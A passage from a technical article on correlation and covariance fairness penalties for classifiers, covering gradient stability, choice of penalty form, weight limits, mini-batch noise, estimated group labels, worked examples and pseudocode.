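This invariance prevents a model from lowering its correlation by shrinking all its scores towards one value, which would lower its covariance. *FAIRRET*, a library of fairness penalties (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), normalises for the same reason, but it divides by the overall average score instead of the standard deviation, so its version is unaffected by rescaling but changes when scores shift. In the batch, each group's average differs from the overall average by 30%. Adding 0.1 to every score reduces this to 25%, although the gap between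 the group averages stays at 0.30.

Adding a constant to every score can change decisions made at a fixed threshold, even though the correlation stays the same. After adding 0.1 to every score in the batch, a threshold of 0.5 selects all four examples in group 1 and still only one in group 0, while the correlation remains 0.73. Only the prediction loss keeps the scores at a sensible level.

### Why the gradient blows up when scores bunch together

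The factor 1 / sd(R) in the gradient grows without limit as the scores approach one another. Moving every score in the batch ten times closer to 0.5 gives group 1 scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.50, and group 0 scores of 0.49, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47. The correlation is still 0.73, but every gradient is ten times larger. The same step size of 0.1 would move group 0's score of 0.51 to 1.33, which is not a valid probability. If all the scores are equal, the correlation is zero divided by zero.

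Scores often bunch together. A newly initialised network often gives nearly the same score to everyone, and when violations are rare, a good classifier gives most compliant items scores close to zero. Bunching makes both the correlation and its gradient unreliable. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) describes the problem for a list of numbers with almost no variance, where a tiny disturbance can greatly change the correlation between the list and its disturbed copy.

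Yan and colleagues add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. With ε = 0.0001, the factor 1 / sd(R) cannot exceed 100. The correlation of the original batch hardly changes, but that of the squeezed batch drops from 0.73 to 0.65, so the constant makes the penalty more stable but less scale-invariant. A constant of 0.00000001, a common default in numerical code, would allow a factor of 10,000 and offer little protection.

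Another remedy is to multiply the correlation by sd(R), treating that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) does this for the opposite problem, in which predictions spread out until the correlation gradient becomes too weak. In a fairness penalty, the gradient would be (1/n) · (z_S − ρ · z_R), which is the same for the original and the squeezed batch. The penalty weight would need adjusting, since at a standard deviation of 0.2 this gradient is one-fifth the size of the plain correlation's.

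### Covariance or correlation

Covariance avoids the division. Its gradient is (sᵢ − s̄)/n, which is the same for every score in a group. Buyl and colleagues plotted the gradients of several penalties on census income data and observed the same uniformity in those based on gaps between group averages. They regard it as a weakness, because the gradient gives little information about which individual scores to change. Their alternative finds the nearest set of scores that meets the fairness criterion and penalises the distance to it. On four datasets, it gave a better trade-off for demographic parity and equal opportunity than their gap-based penalty.

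*Fair Property Tax* (Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses covariance for a related problem. Working with the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, the researchers wanted to stop a valuation model from overvaluing cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Their penalty is the squared covariance between the model's error and the sale price, both on a log scale. The spread of sale prices is fixed by the data, so the covariance is proportional to the slope of the error on price, which they wanted to flatten. A correlation would also divide by the spread of the model's errors, which changes during training. Sale price is not a sensitive attribute, but the same argument applies to one with two groups, because the slope of the score on S is then exactly the gap m₁ − m₀.

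One of their two methods uses the covariance itself, and the other uses a bound on it. With settings chosen by cross-validation, the methods reduced the standard measure of price-related bias by 22% to 49% on later sales. The assessor's office has added the covariance penalty as an option in its public modelling software.

When developers can fix the scale of the scores, for instance by using probabilities, penalizing covariance instead of correlation gives a stable gradient with little downside. Correlation is more useful when the scale can drift, as it can with logits, or when the same penalty weight has to work for several models.

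Matloff and Zhang (2022), in *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML*, object that correlation is meant for two continuous variables, not for a group code of 0 or 1. When they measure fairness, they replace the code with the probability, given a person's features, that the person belongs to the group. If the score depends only on the features, its covariance with the true probability is the same as its covariance with the code, and only the standard deviation in the denominator differs. For example, if half the people have a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and every correlation is 2.5 times larger. In a penalty, that is the same as multiplying λ by 2.5, so the replacement matters less for training than for measurement, where it is informative because it compares the score with the group information that the features contain.

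### Absolute value, square or signed term

The absolute value is not the only option, since a developer can also square the correlation or leave it signed. The three forms multiply the gradient of ρ by different factors:

| Penalty | ρ = 0.73 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, ρ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value, \|ρ\| | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Square, ρ² | 1.46 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

As a toy problem, let g be the gap in average scores, and suppose the prediction loss is ½(g − 0.30)², which is smallest at a gap of 0.30. Adding λ|g| moves the gap that minimises the total loss to 0.30 − λ and holds it at zero once λ reaches 0.30. Adding λg² moves it to 0.30 / (1 + 2λ), which is 0.19 at λ = 0.30 and 0.04 at λ = 3, and never reaches zero. Adding the signed term λg also gives 0.30 − λ, but the gap becomes negative once λ exceeds 0.30. At λ = 0.5 it is −0.20, which favours the other group.

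The absolute value can therefore close a gap completely at a finite weight, but its gradient reverses abruptly at zero, so with a fixed step size the gap tends to hop back and forth across zero. The square's gradient shrinks smoothly as the gap closes, which makes training smoother but leaves a small gap. The square is also easy to interpret, because ρ² is the share of the variance in one variable that the other explains. Matloff and Zhang give this as their reason for squaring in their own measure. In the batch, ρ² is 0.53, so group membership accounts for 53% of the variance in scores.

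The signed form looks like the worst choice, but theory favours it in one respect. Song and colleagues analyse logistic regression with a signed covariance on the logit. For each example, the loss is

L(yᵢ, tᵢ) + λ · (sᵢ − p) · tᵢ

where tᵢ is the logit. Each example contributes a separate term, and the sum is convex in the logits. If the model is flexible enough to fit any function, the best probability to output is

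η − λ · (g − p)

where η is again the probability that Y = 1 given a person's features, and g is the probability that S = 1. Thresholding this output at 0.5 reproduces the best decision rule for demographic parity. An absolute covariance has the same gradient as long as the gap keeps its sign.

The training problem has no solution when the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1. For a person with η = 0.1 and g − p = 0.4, a weight of 0.3 gives 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.02. No logit produces a negative probability, so the loss keeps falling as the logit goes to minus infinity. The weight has to stay below 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for this person, and the lowest such limit over all people applies to the whole model.

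In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the limit was 1.18. The classifier stayed close to the best achievable trade-off below that limit and became much worse above it. They had to bound the features, because otherwise the limit would have been zero. Absolute and squared penalties do not have this problem, since neither can fall below zero.

### Logit or probability

Zafar and colleagues use the logit, which keeps the problem convex, while Buyl and colleagues use probabilities. Beutel and colleagues' model outputs an estimated rating that is already close to the probability scale.

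For the eight examples, the correlation is 0.73 on probabilities and 0.72 on logits. If the model raises group 1's top score from 0.8 to 0.999, the correlation on probabilities falls only to 0.70, but the correlation on logits falls to 0.55. The gap in average logits doubles from 1.35 to 2.73, and the covariance on logits doubles with it, but the single logit of 6.9 inflates the standard deviation enough to lower the correlation. One extreme example can therefore make a logit penalty much smaller if it uses correlation, or much larger if it uses covariance. Bounded surrogates limit this influence by mapping the scores to a bounded range before averaging them.

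Two groups can also have equal average logits but different average probabilities, and vice versa. If group 1 has two logits of 2 and group 0 has logits of 4 and 0, both groups have an average logit of 2, but the average probability is 0.88 for group 1 and 0.74 for group 0.

If the decision were a random draw with probability R, a group's average score would be its expected rate of positive decisions, and a gap of zero between groups would be exact demographic parity. Most systems apply a threshold instead, so Buyl and colleagues treat the statistic on probabilities as an approximation. Passing the gradient from a probability back to the logit multiplies it by R(1 − R), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A penalty on probabilities therefore acts mostly on uncertain cases, which suits a threshold near 0.5 much better than one of 0.95.

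### Pseudocode

The function below computes the absolute correlation on one batch. It works for the overall penalty and for either within-label penalty.

```
function corr_penalty(r, s, keep, eps):
    r = r[keep]
    s = s[keep]
    if s has fewer than two distinct values:
        return 0
    r_dev = r - mean(r)
    s_dev = s - mean(s)
    cov  = mean(r_dev * s_dev)        # multiply first, then average
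    sd_r = sqrt(mean(r_dev^2) + eps)
    sd_s = sqrt(mean(s_dev^2))
    return abs(cov / (sd_r * sd_s))

for each batch (x, y, s):
    t = model(x)                      # logits; s is not an input
    r = sigmoid(t)                    # probabilities
    loss = mean(log_loss(y, t))
    loss = loss + lam1 * corr_penalty(r, s, y == 1, 0.0001)
    loss = loss + lam0 * corr_penalty(r, s, y == 0, 0.0001)
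    update the model using the gradient of loss
```

This version has both within-label terms, and setting lam1 or lam0 to zero drops one of them. The overall penalty replaces both with a single call that has every example in `keep`. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient, so the developer doesn't need to write the formula for ∂ρ/∂rᵢ. A hand-worked batch is still a good test. The eight scores should give 0.73, and the gradients should match the table to about two decimal places, with small differences because of ε.

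The prediction loss is an average over the batch. If the code sums the losses instead, a penalty weight chosen for the average is too small by a factor equal to the batch size. The early return handles batches in which all the selected examples belong to one group, because the correlation is undefined there.

Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees into one model. To train them, libraries such as LightGBM use a first and a second derivative for each example. A covariance or correlation penalty depends on all the examples together, so its full second derivative also includes terms for pairs of examples. Acevedo Villena and colleagues supply the exact first derivative of their squared covariance and keep only the second-derivative terms that involve a single example.

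Their other method avoids the issue with an upper bound on the squared covariance, which turns the penalty into extra weight on squared errors for very cheap and very expensive homes. That method does not transfer to two groups. The extra weight would be proportional to (sᵢ − s̄)², which is 0.25 for everyone when the groups are the same size, so the balance between them would not change. With a 10% minority, this term would be 0.81 for the minority and 0.01 for the majority, which would make the model more accurate for the smaller group but would not directly penalize the gap.

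## Setting the penalty weight and training the model

The penalty weight λ changes each person's score by an amount that depends on how strongly that person's features point to one group. For logistic regression with a signed covariance penalty on the logit, the ideal score is the one that Song and colleagues derive, as given earlier:

η − λ · (g − p)

Here η is the probability that Y = 1 given a person's features, g is the probability that S = 1 given the same features, and p is the share of people with S = 1, the group with the higher average score.

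Suppose p = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. Applicant A has a 0.7 probability of repaying a loan and, judging by the features alone, a 0.8 probability of belonging to S = 1. For applicant B, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.2.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of applicant A | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Score of applicant B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The model switches from accepting A to refusing A at λ = 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. At λ = 1 it accepts B and refuses A, although A is more likely to repay. The model never receives either applicant's group. A has a one-in-five chance of belonging to S = 0, the group that the penalty is meant to help, and in that case the model refuses A a loan for resembling the other group.

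With an absolute covariance penalty on the logit, the effective weight equals λ until the groups' average logits are equal, then stays at the value that keeps them equal. Raising λ further does not change the ideal solution, so the results of a sweep over λ stop changing, and any remaining gap in decisions will persist.

### The largest usable weight

The weight has a limit, as explained earlier, because the formula must give a value between 0 and 1 for everyone. In general, the limit is the smaller of

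- the lowest value of η / (g − p) among people with g above p, and
- the lowest value of (1 − η) / (p − g) among people with g below p.

The limit is 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 for applicant A and 0.55 / 0.3 ≈ 1.83 for applicant B. A third applicant with η = 0.9 and g = 0.25 has a limit of 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

Beyond the limit, the training objective has no minimum. If q is the formula's value and t is the logit, one person's expected loss is log(1 + eᵗ) − q·t. When t is large, log(1 + eᵗ) is almost equal to t, so the loss is about (1 − q)·t. At λ = 0.48 the third applicant has q = 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 1.02. The loss is then about −2 at a logit of 100 and about −20 at a logit of 1,000, and raising the logit further always lowers it. In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, limits the logit's growth. The fitted scores then depend on the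 stopping time or the strength of the weight decay instead of the intended trade-off.

A developer cannot compute this limit exactly because η and g are unknown. People whose outcome is nearly certain determine the limit, and estimates are least reliable for them. Logits that grow without bound during a sweep are a more practical warning.

### When the surrogate gives the right decisions

Song and colleagues call a pair of losses consistent if minimising the training objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the real objective. For demographic parity, they reduce consistency to conditions on the slopes of the losses at a logit of zero.

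The prediction loss must push the logit up for people with Y = 1 and down for people with Y = 0. The slopes of the logistic loss are −0.5 for Y = 1 and +0.5 for Y = 0, a difference of −1. The slopes of the fairness term must have the same difference between the two groups, and those of the signed covariance term do. The average pushes must also balance at the decision threshold, which they do when false positives and false negatives count equally.

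Because of the matching condition, a penalty weight tuned with one prediction loss cannot be carried over to another. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has slopes of −1 and +1, a difference of −2. With the same covariance term, it puts the boundary where η − 0.5 = (λ/2) · (g − p), so a stated weight of 0.6 acts like 0.3.

Consistency holds in an ideal case, with unlimited data, a model that can represent any function and a weight below the limit. For a model that falls short of this ideal, Song and colleagues show that the excess in the real objective is at most the square root of half the excess in the training objective. A model within 0.02 of the best training objective is thus within 0.1 of the best real one, and guaranteeing 0.01 requires a training excess of 0.0002. This guarantee is weak for a neural network because its distance from the best possible objective is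 unknown.

In their simulation, with 20,000 examples and 20 repetitions, training with the target weight of 0.6 gave the best decisions. But the model received the true η and g as inputs, which no real developer has.

### A credit-default model

The same researchers trained models on the credit records mentioned earlier. A positive decision means predicting a serious default within two years. They applied the penalty only to borrowers who defaulted, to equalise true-positive rates between the age groups. They counted a missed default as four times as bad as a false alarm.

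Without a penalty, a support vector machine had a gap of 0.127 between the two true-positive rates. The gap fell to 0.0015 at λ = 0.9, while the cost-weighted error barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. The gap then grew to 0.489 at λ = 2. The gradient of the hinge loss with respect to a score has a fixed maximum size, but the gradient of the linear fairness term grows in proportion to λ. Once the fairness gradient exceeded that of the hinge loss, it kept raising the scores of borrowers under 25 after the gap had closed, and the error rose too. For logistic regression, the best weight was about 0.4, where the gap was 0.0051.

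The U-shape is strong evidence that a larger weight can make a model less fair when the penalty is signed. The reported gap of 0.0015 is less reliable. About 6.7% of the 150,000 borrowers defaulted, and 2.2% of those defaulters, roughly 217 people, were under 25. One correct prediction more or fewer among them changes their true-positive rate by 0.0046, three times the reported gap. With a true-positive rate of about 0.36, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.03. The researchers also chose λ = 0.9 using the same predictions they used to report the gap, which tends to make the gap look smaller.

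### Noise from mini-batches

Song and colleagues' algorithm computes the objective over the whole training set. Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, so each step uses only a noisy estimate of the gap.

Take a batch of 256 in which 5% of examples, about 13, come from the smaller group, and let the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the gap in average scores is

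0.2 × √(1/12.8 + 1/243.2) ≈ 0.057

Almost all of the noise in a batch's estimate of the gap comes from the smaller group. If the true gap is zero, the estimates scatter around zero, but their absolute values average about 0.046, so a penalty on the absolute value is positive in practically every batch. If the true gap is 0.05, the estimate has the wrong sign in about one batch in five, and those steps widen the gap.

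Dividing by the standard deviations turns the gap into a correlation, whose noise depends only on the batch size n. When the true correlation is zero, the absolute value of the measured correlation averages about 0.8 / √n, or 0.05 for a batch of 256. At that batch size, a penalty of 0.05 in the training log may be only noise. A given gap produces a smaller correlation when one group is small, so the gap is harder to distinguish from noise, even though the noise is no larger.

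*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of distances between two groups' score distributions, the penalty computed from samples is, on average, at least as large as the true penalty. With a covariance penalty, this upward bias shrinks when the scores bunch together, so training can lower the average penalty by making the scores less informative. A correlation penalty does not have this problem, because rescaling the scores does not change it.

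For a squared gap, the bias has a simple correction. Applied to group averages, the method in *Metrizing Fairness* amounts to

(m₁ − m₀)² − v₁/n₁ − v₀/n₀

where m₁ and m₀ are the batch averages, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples, and v₁ and v₀ are the sample variances, computed with n₁ − 1 and n₀ − 1 in the denominator. In the earlier batch of eight, the squared gap is 0.09 and the corrected value is 0.077. The correction needs at least two examples from each group, and the result can be negative when the observed gap is smaller than the noise.

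The researchers tested the correction with a penalty that compares whole score distributions. On a drug-use dataset with 1,413 training examples, results with the uncorrected penalty depended heavily on batch size. With the correction, accuracy and fairness were nearly the same at every batch size, over ten repetitions. In a regression task with simulated data, the model trained with the uncorrected penalty stopped improving after about 500 examples when batches had 4 examples, but was still improving after 4,000 when they had 50.

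Within-label penalties are computed from even fewer examples. If 10% of the examples in the batch of 256 have Y = 1, the batch will contain 1.3 members of the smaller group with Y = 1 on average, and 28% of batches will contain none. In the credit data, 69% of random batches of 256 would contain no defaulter under 25. The pseudocode above returns zero for such a batch, so the penalty would act in fewer than a third of the steps, with only one or two defaulters under 25 in the batch each time.

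### Larger batches, fixed group shares and running averages

Enlarging the batch from 256 to 4,096 cuts the standard error in the example to a quarter, about 0.014. Buyl and colleagues compared an unfair classifier's average penalty over batches of different sizes with its penalty over all 39,133 test examples. The two were close once batches reached about 1,024 examples, and the researchers used 4,096 to be safe. However, the penalty is easier to estimate when the gap is large, because the noise becomes large relative to the remaining gap as training closes it.

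When memory is limited, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the model. This lowers the variance of each update but leaves the bias in place, because the penalty still takes an absolute value for each small batch. When the true gap is zero, sixteen batches of 256 give an average penalty of 0.046, while one batch of 4,096 gives 0.011. *FairNVT* (2026), a study of image classifiers, tests smaller batches with a fairness loss of this kind. Performance barely changed when the groups made up 57% and 43% of the data, but performance on the main task dropped noticeably when the split was 77% and 23%.

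Another remedy is stratified sampling, which fixes the number of examples from each group in every batch. It also makes the batch gaps average to the gap over the whole dataset, which can fail when the groups' shares vary. Suppose one batch has three people from group 1 and one from group 0, all with a score of 0.8, and another has one from group 1 and three from group 0, all with a score of 0.2. Each batch has a gap of zero, but over both batches group 1 averages 0.65 and group 0 averages 0.35. More generally, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that if every batch has the same group shares, a limit on the gap within each batch also holds for the whole dataset, and that varying shares add correction terms.

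Each group's share of a batch doesn't have to match its share of the population. Taking half of each batch from each group lowers the standard error in the example from 0.057 to 0.025 without enlarging the batch. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tried this on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, with gender as the attribute. They trained with a penalty on the gap between the groups' average scores and measured the gap on new data. Balanced batches reduced it from 0.025 to 0.003 with 2,000 training examples, but only from 0.056 to 0.042 with 250. The comparison doesn't show whether accuracy fell.

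Balanced batches change the prediction loss too. *FairBatch* (2020) explains that a batch with altered group shares estimates the gradient of a reweighted loss. If a 5% minority fills half of each batch, each of its members counts 19 times as much as a member of the majority. This reweighting may be welcome, but a developer who combines it with the penalty cannot tell which one closed the gap. Weighting the minority's prediction losses by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and the majority's by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 restores the original objective. It is simpler to draw a random batch for the prediction loss and a balanced one for the penalty. Either way, the penalty weight needs retuning, because a given gap produces 5.3 times as much covariance in a balanced batch.

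A running average of the gap pools information from earlier batches. The version below uses it to penalise the squared gap.

```
G = 0                                   # running average of the gap
for each step:
    (x, y) = random batch               # for the prediction loss
    (u, s) = batch with fixed numbers from each group
    r    = sigmoid(model(u))
    gap  = mean(r[s == 1]) - mean(r[s == 0])
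    loss = mean(log_loss(y, model(x))) + lam * 2 * G * gap
    update the model using the gradient of loss
    G = 0.9 * G + 0.1 * gap             # treat G as a constant
```

The gradient of gap² is 2 · gap · (gradient of gap). The code estimates the gap from earlier batches and its gradient from the current one, so the noise in the two factors is independent and the upward bias disappears. If the model changes slowly, the standard error of G is about 0.23 times that of a single batch, or 0.013 in the example, so G almost never has the wrong sign when the true gap is 0.05. If the model changes quickly, G lags behind it and the gap can swing around zero. A lower learning rate reduces the swings.

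Some methods build such corrections into the optimiser. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) presents one for demographic parity that is guaranteed to converge at any batch size. On the Adult income data, its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was nearly the same with batches of 4 as with the full dataset. At a batch size of 1, none of the three competing penalties beat a naive baseline.

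Even with the noise removed from training, a small gap on the training data may not persist on new data. Laakom and colleagues found larger gaps on test data than on training data for every method they tried on COMPAS, especially with few examples. Some fairness penalties doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. Their theoretical bound depends on the sizes of the two groups for an overall penalty, and on the size of the smallest combination of group and label for a within-label penalty.

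### When group labels are scarce or estimated

A penalty can still work when only a few users have shared their group, as in the Google system, because the prediction loss can use every labelled item while the correlation uses only items whose group is known. Those items need their own batches, because if 2% of items have a known group, a random batch of 256 contains about five such items. Beutel and colleagues drew separate mini-batches of compliant items for the penalty.

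People who disclose their group may differ from those who don't, and collecting more data from volunteers will not fix this. If volunteers are mostly long-standing users, the penalty mostly equalises scores among them. An auditor should compare volunteers with everyone else on the features and scores available for both.

If no group labels exist, a developer can try to estimate them. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, do this in three steps. They first choose features likely to differ between groups, such as age, marital status and relationship status, and fit a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several hidden groups and gives each person a probability of belonging to each one. They then subtract from every feature the part that a linear regression can predict from those probabilities. Finally, they fit a logistic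 regression with the penalty

λ · √(C₁² + C₂² + … + δ)

where Cₖ is n times the covariance between the predicted probability of Y = 1 and the estimated probability of belonging to group k. The small constant δ gives the penalty a smooth gradient at zero. The formula handles any number of groups, and with two groups it reduces to the absolute covariance apart from a constant factor and δ.

The mixture model estimated group membership poorly. Lin and Booth measure this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher estimated probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.70 for sex in the Adult data, 0.62 for race in COMPAS and 0.57 for sex in a set of heart recordings. The model is fitted without real group labels, so its hidden groups may not correspond to sex or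 race. In the Adult data, they could partly separate married from unmarried people.

With λ = 0.3, accuracy on Adult was 83.7%, compared with 85.6% without any fairness method. The equalized-odds gap, the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, fell from 0.046 to 0.025. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.242 to 0.130, and accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. The demographic-parity results are harder to judge. Lin and Booth report a fall from 0.089 to 0.058 on Adult, but the second figure comes from a different measure, which compares estimated groups. They caution that errors in the estimates may limit how well the real groups are protected.

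What a penalty on estimated groups leaves out can be written down. Let Z be the features used for the estimate, and let ĝ = P(S = 1 | Z). Then

Cov(R, S) = Cov(R, ĝ) + E[Cov(R, S | Z)]

The penalty acts on the first term. The second term, the link between score and group among people with the same Z, remains if the model has other features that carry information about the group. For example, a classifier with access to first names could have zero covariance with an estimate of sex based on marital status and still favour one sex. Even a small sample with real group labels is best reserved for measuring the true gap, whatever group information the training penalty uses.

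### What happened in production

Beutel and colleagues trained each version of their policy classifier ten times and averaged the results. They measured the false-positive ratio, which is a group's false-positive rate divided by everyone else's, so 1 means parity.

| Model | Ratio for Group 1 | Ratio for Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no penalty | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| With an adversary for Group 1 | 1.04 | not given |
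| With a correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| With a correlation penalty for each group | not given | 1.11 |

A large part of Group 1's improvement came from replacing the original linear model with a neural network with one hidden layer, before adversarial training or the correlation penalty was applied. This change lowered Group 1's ratio to 1.44. The paper gives the linear model's ratio as 5.3 in one place and 2.62 in another, perhaps because it switches between the plain ratio and the version that accounts for item difficulty. This is a reason to try a better model before adding a penalty, or along with one. However, the larger model raised false-positive rates for both Group 2 and the users compared with it.

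Penalising the correlation with Group 1 moved Group 2's ratio only from 1.37 to 1.31, so each group that matters needs its own term. With both terms in the loss, Group 2's ratio fell to 1.11, but its own false-positive rate did not fall. Because the ratio divides that rate by the rate for users outside Group 2, it improved only because the classifier made more false-positive errors on those other users. Their rate must have risen by at least 1.37 / 1.11 − 1, or 23%. The paper elsewhere gives 1.25 as Group 2's ratio without a penalty, which would make the rise at least 13%. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that Group 2's error rate did not improve and argue for making the model more accurate as well as narrowing the gap.

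Google withheld the absolute error rates as too sensitive to publish. A ratio of 1.05 could mean 1.05% against 1%, or 21% against 20%, which would wrong 20 times as many users in a population of the same size.

### Sweeping the weight

No formula gives the right λ for a real model, so developers train the model with many values and compare the results. The amount of accuracy lost to the penalty varies a great deal between problems. In one of Lin and Booth's simulations, the strongest predictor of the outcome also carried information about the group, and the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as λ went from 0 to 3. When the strongest predictor carried no information about the group, the error rate stayed between 18% and 25%.

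A workable procedure has six steps.

1. **Settle the target before training.** Name the gap in decisions that matters, the largest acceptable size and the threshold. If the real system has a fixed threshold, use it for every λ. If not, choose the threshold again for each λ on validation data, which are examples held back from training.
2. **Check that the validation data can detect the target.** If the smaller group has 2,000 true negatives and a false-positive rate near 8%, the standard error of its rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or 0.6 percentage points. Such data cannot confirm a gap below half a point.
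3. **Train over a wide grid on a logarithmic scale, including λ = 0.** For classification, the experiments in *Metrizing Fairness* used 25 values from 0.00001 to 10. A cheaper start is one value per power of ten, followed by a finer grid where the gap begins to move. When the gap shrinks steadily, repeatedly halving an interval of λ values takes fewer runs.
4. **Repeat each setting with different random seeds.** Five to ten runs are common in the studies above. In one of Lin and Booth's simulations, both the error and the gap varied more between runs at larger weights, so a single lucky run can look like a good compromise.
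5. **Record more than accuracy and the penalty.** Log the signed gap, each group's own error rates, the share of positive decisions and the largest logits. The penalty's value is a poor guide because of the noise floor and because it measures scores instead of decisions.
6. **Choose the most accurate setting that meets the target with a margin for error, then measure it once on untouched test data.** The chosen setting looks slightly too good on the validation data, because chance helped it to win.

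In a hypothetical sweep for a moderation classifier, the target is a gap in false-positive rates of at most 3 percentage points, and the standard error is 0.6.

| λ | Accuracy | False-positive gap (points) | Share of items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 9.0 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 85.9% | 7.2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 85.6% | 3.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 84.9% | 1.2 | 14% |
| 3 | 82.5% | −0.8 | 11% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 0.1 | 1% |

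The developer should pick λ = 1. Its gap is still within the target, at 2.2 points, after adding 1.64 standard errors, the usual margin for one-sided 95% confidence. At λ = 3 the gap has changed sign and accuracy is 2.4 points lower. The gap is smallest at λ = 10, but there the classifier removes almost nothing, and a classifier that removes nothing has equal error rates for all groups. Song and colleagues had the same problem before adding any penalty. Their support vector machine, trained with equal weight on both kinds of error, missed every default, so its true-positive rate was zero in both age groups.

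## Two groups: equal average scores and unequal decisions

A sweep over λ has to record the gap in decisions separately from the penalty, because the penalty can fall to zero while the gap stays open. With two groups, this could not happen if the penalty acted on the decisions themselves. Putting the decision D in place of the score in the two-group covariance formula gives

Cov(D, S) = p(1 − p) · [P(D = 1 | S = 1) − P(D = 1 | S = 0)]

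where p is again the share of people with S = 1. The covariance is zero exactly when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. D takes only the values 0 and 1, so its rate of ones fixes its whole distribution, and equal rates mean that D and S are independent. For two binary variables, zero correlation and independence are therefore the same condition, and a linear measure misses nothing. The argument also works among people who share a true label. If D and S have zero covariance within Y = 1 and within Y = 0, the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly.

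Gradient descent cannot use D, so training puts the score in its place. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show where this replacement enters. They write the decision gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, as an average over everyone:

decision gap = E[ (S − p) / (p(1 − p)) · 1(t > 0) ]

Here t is a score with its threshold at zero, such as a logit, and 1(t > 0) equals 1 when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing 1(t > 0) with t gives Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, up to a constant factor. The constraint then counts a logit of 0.1 as 0.1 and a logit of 8 as 8, although both lead to the same decision. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* has the same mismatch, because it applies its penalty to logits but judges demographic parity from thresholded decisions.

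After the replacement, zero covariance means only that the two groups have equal average scores (mean independence). The scores can still spread around that average differently in each group.

### Two examples with zero correlation

In the first example, the score is a probability and the groups are the same size. Everyone in group A scores 0.4. Half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.7, so group B also averages 0.4, and the correlation between score and group is zero.

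| Threshold | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, nobody in group A gets a positive decision and half of group B does, which gives a correlation of 0.58 between decision and group. At 0.3 the gap is just as large but favours group A. The groups reach parity only when the threshold is so low or so high that everyone gets the same decision. The score also identifies the group perfectly, because only members of group A score 0.4.

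A model could produce this pattern if it had useful information about only one group. If group A's records don't help predict who will repay, the best estimate for each member is the group average. Group B's records do help, so its members' scores differ.

The gap in acceptance rates can be much larger than 50 points. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.49, while 95% of group B scores 0.51 and the other 5% scores 0.11. Both groups average 0.49, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts none of group A and 95% of group B.

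In the second example, both groups have normally distributed scores with an average of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The correlation between group and score is again zero.

| Threshold | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 50 |

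Only a threshold of 0 gives parity. The gap between the two groups' rates peaks at about 16 percentage points near a threshold of 1.4, but the ratio of the rates keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the scores are logits, a moderation service that removes posts only above a probability of 0.95 has a threshold of 2.94, and it would remove 0.16% of group A's posts and 7.1% of group B's.

If the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, equalizing their averages makes the distributions identical, so every threshold gives both groups the same rate of positive decisions. The more the distributions differ in spread or shape, the less a zero correlation implies about decisions.

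### The intercept and the few extreme scores

Adding a constant to every score leaves the covariance unchanged, so a covariance constraint on the logits of a linear model does not depend on the model's intercept. Lohaus and colleagues illustrate this by training a linear classifier under the constraint on 600 artificial data points in two dimensions, then shifting its boundary without rotating it. The linear measure stayed the same, but the decision gap changed. In the second example above, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 is equivalent to lowering the intercept by 1, and doing so increases the gap from 0 to 15 points. An operator who adjusts the threshold after training can therefore reopen a gap without changing the correlation.

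A covariance computed on probabilities does change with the intercept. Suppose everyone in group A has a logit of 0 and group B is split evenly between −2 and 2. Both groups have an average probability of 0.5. Subtracting 2 from every logit changes the averages to 0.12 for group A and 0.26 for group B, so the covariance is no longer zero. Using probabilities is only a partial improvement, because the first example above used them and still had a gap of 50 points.

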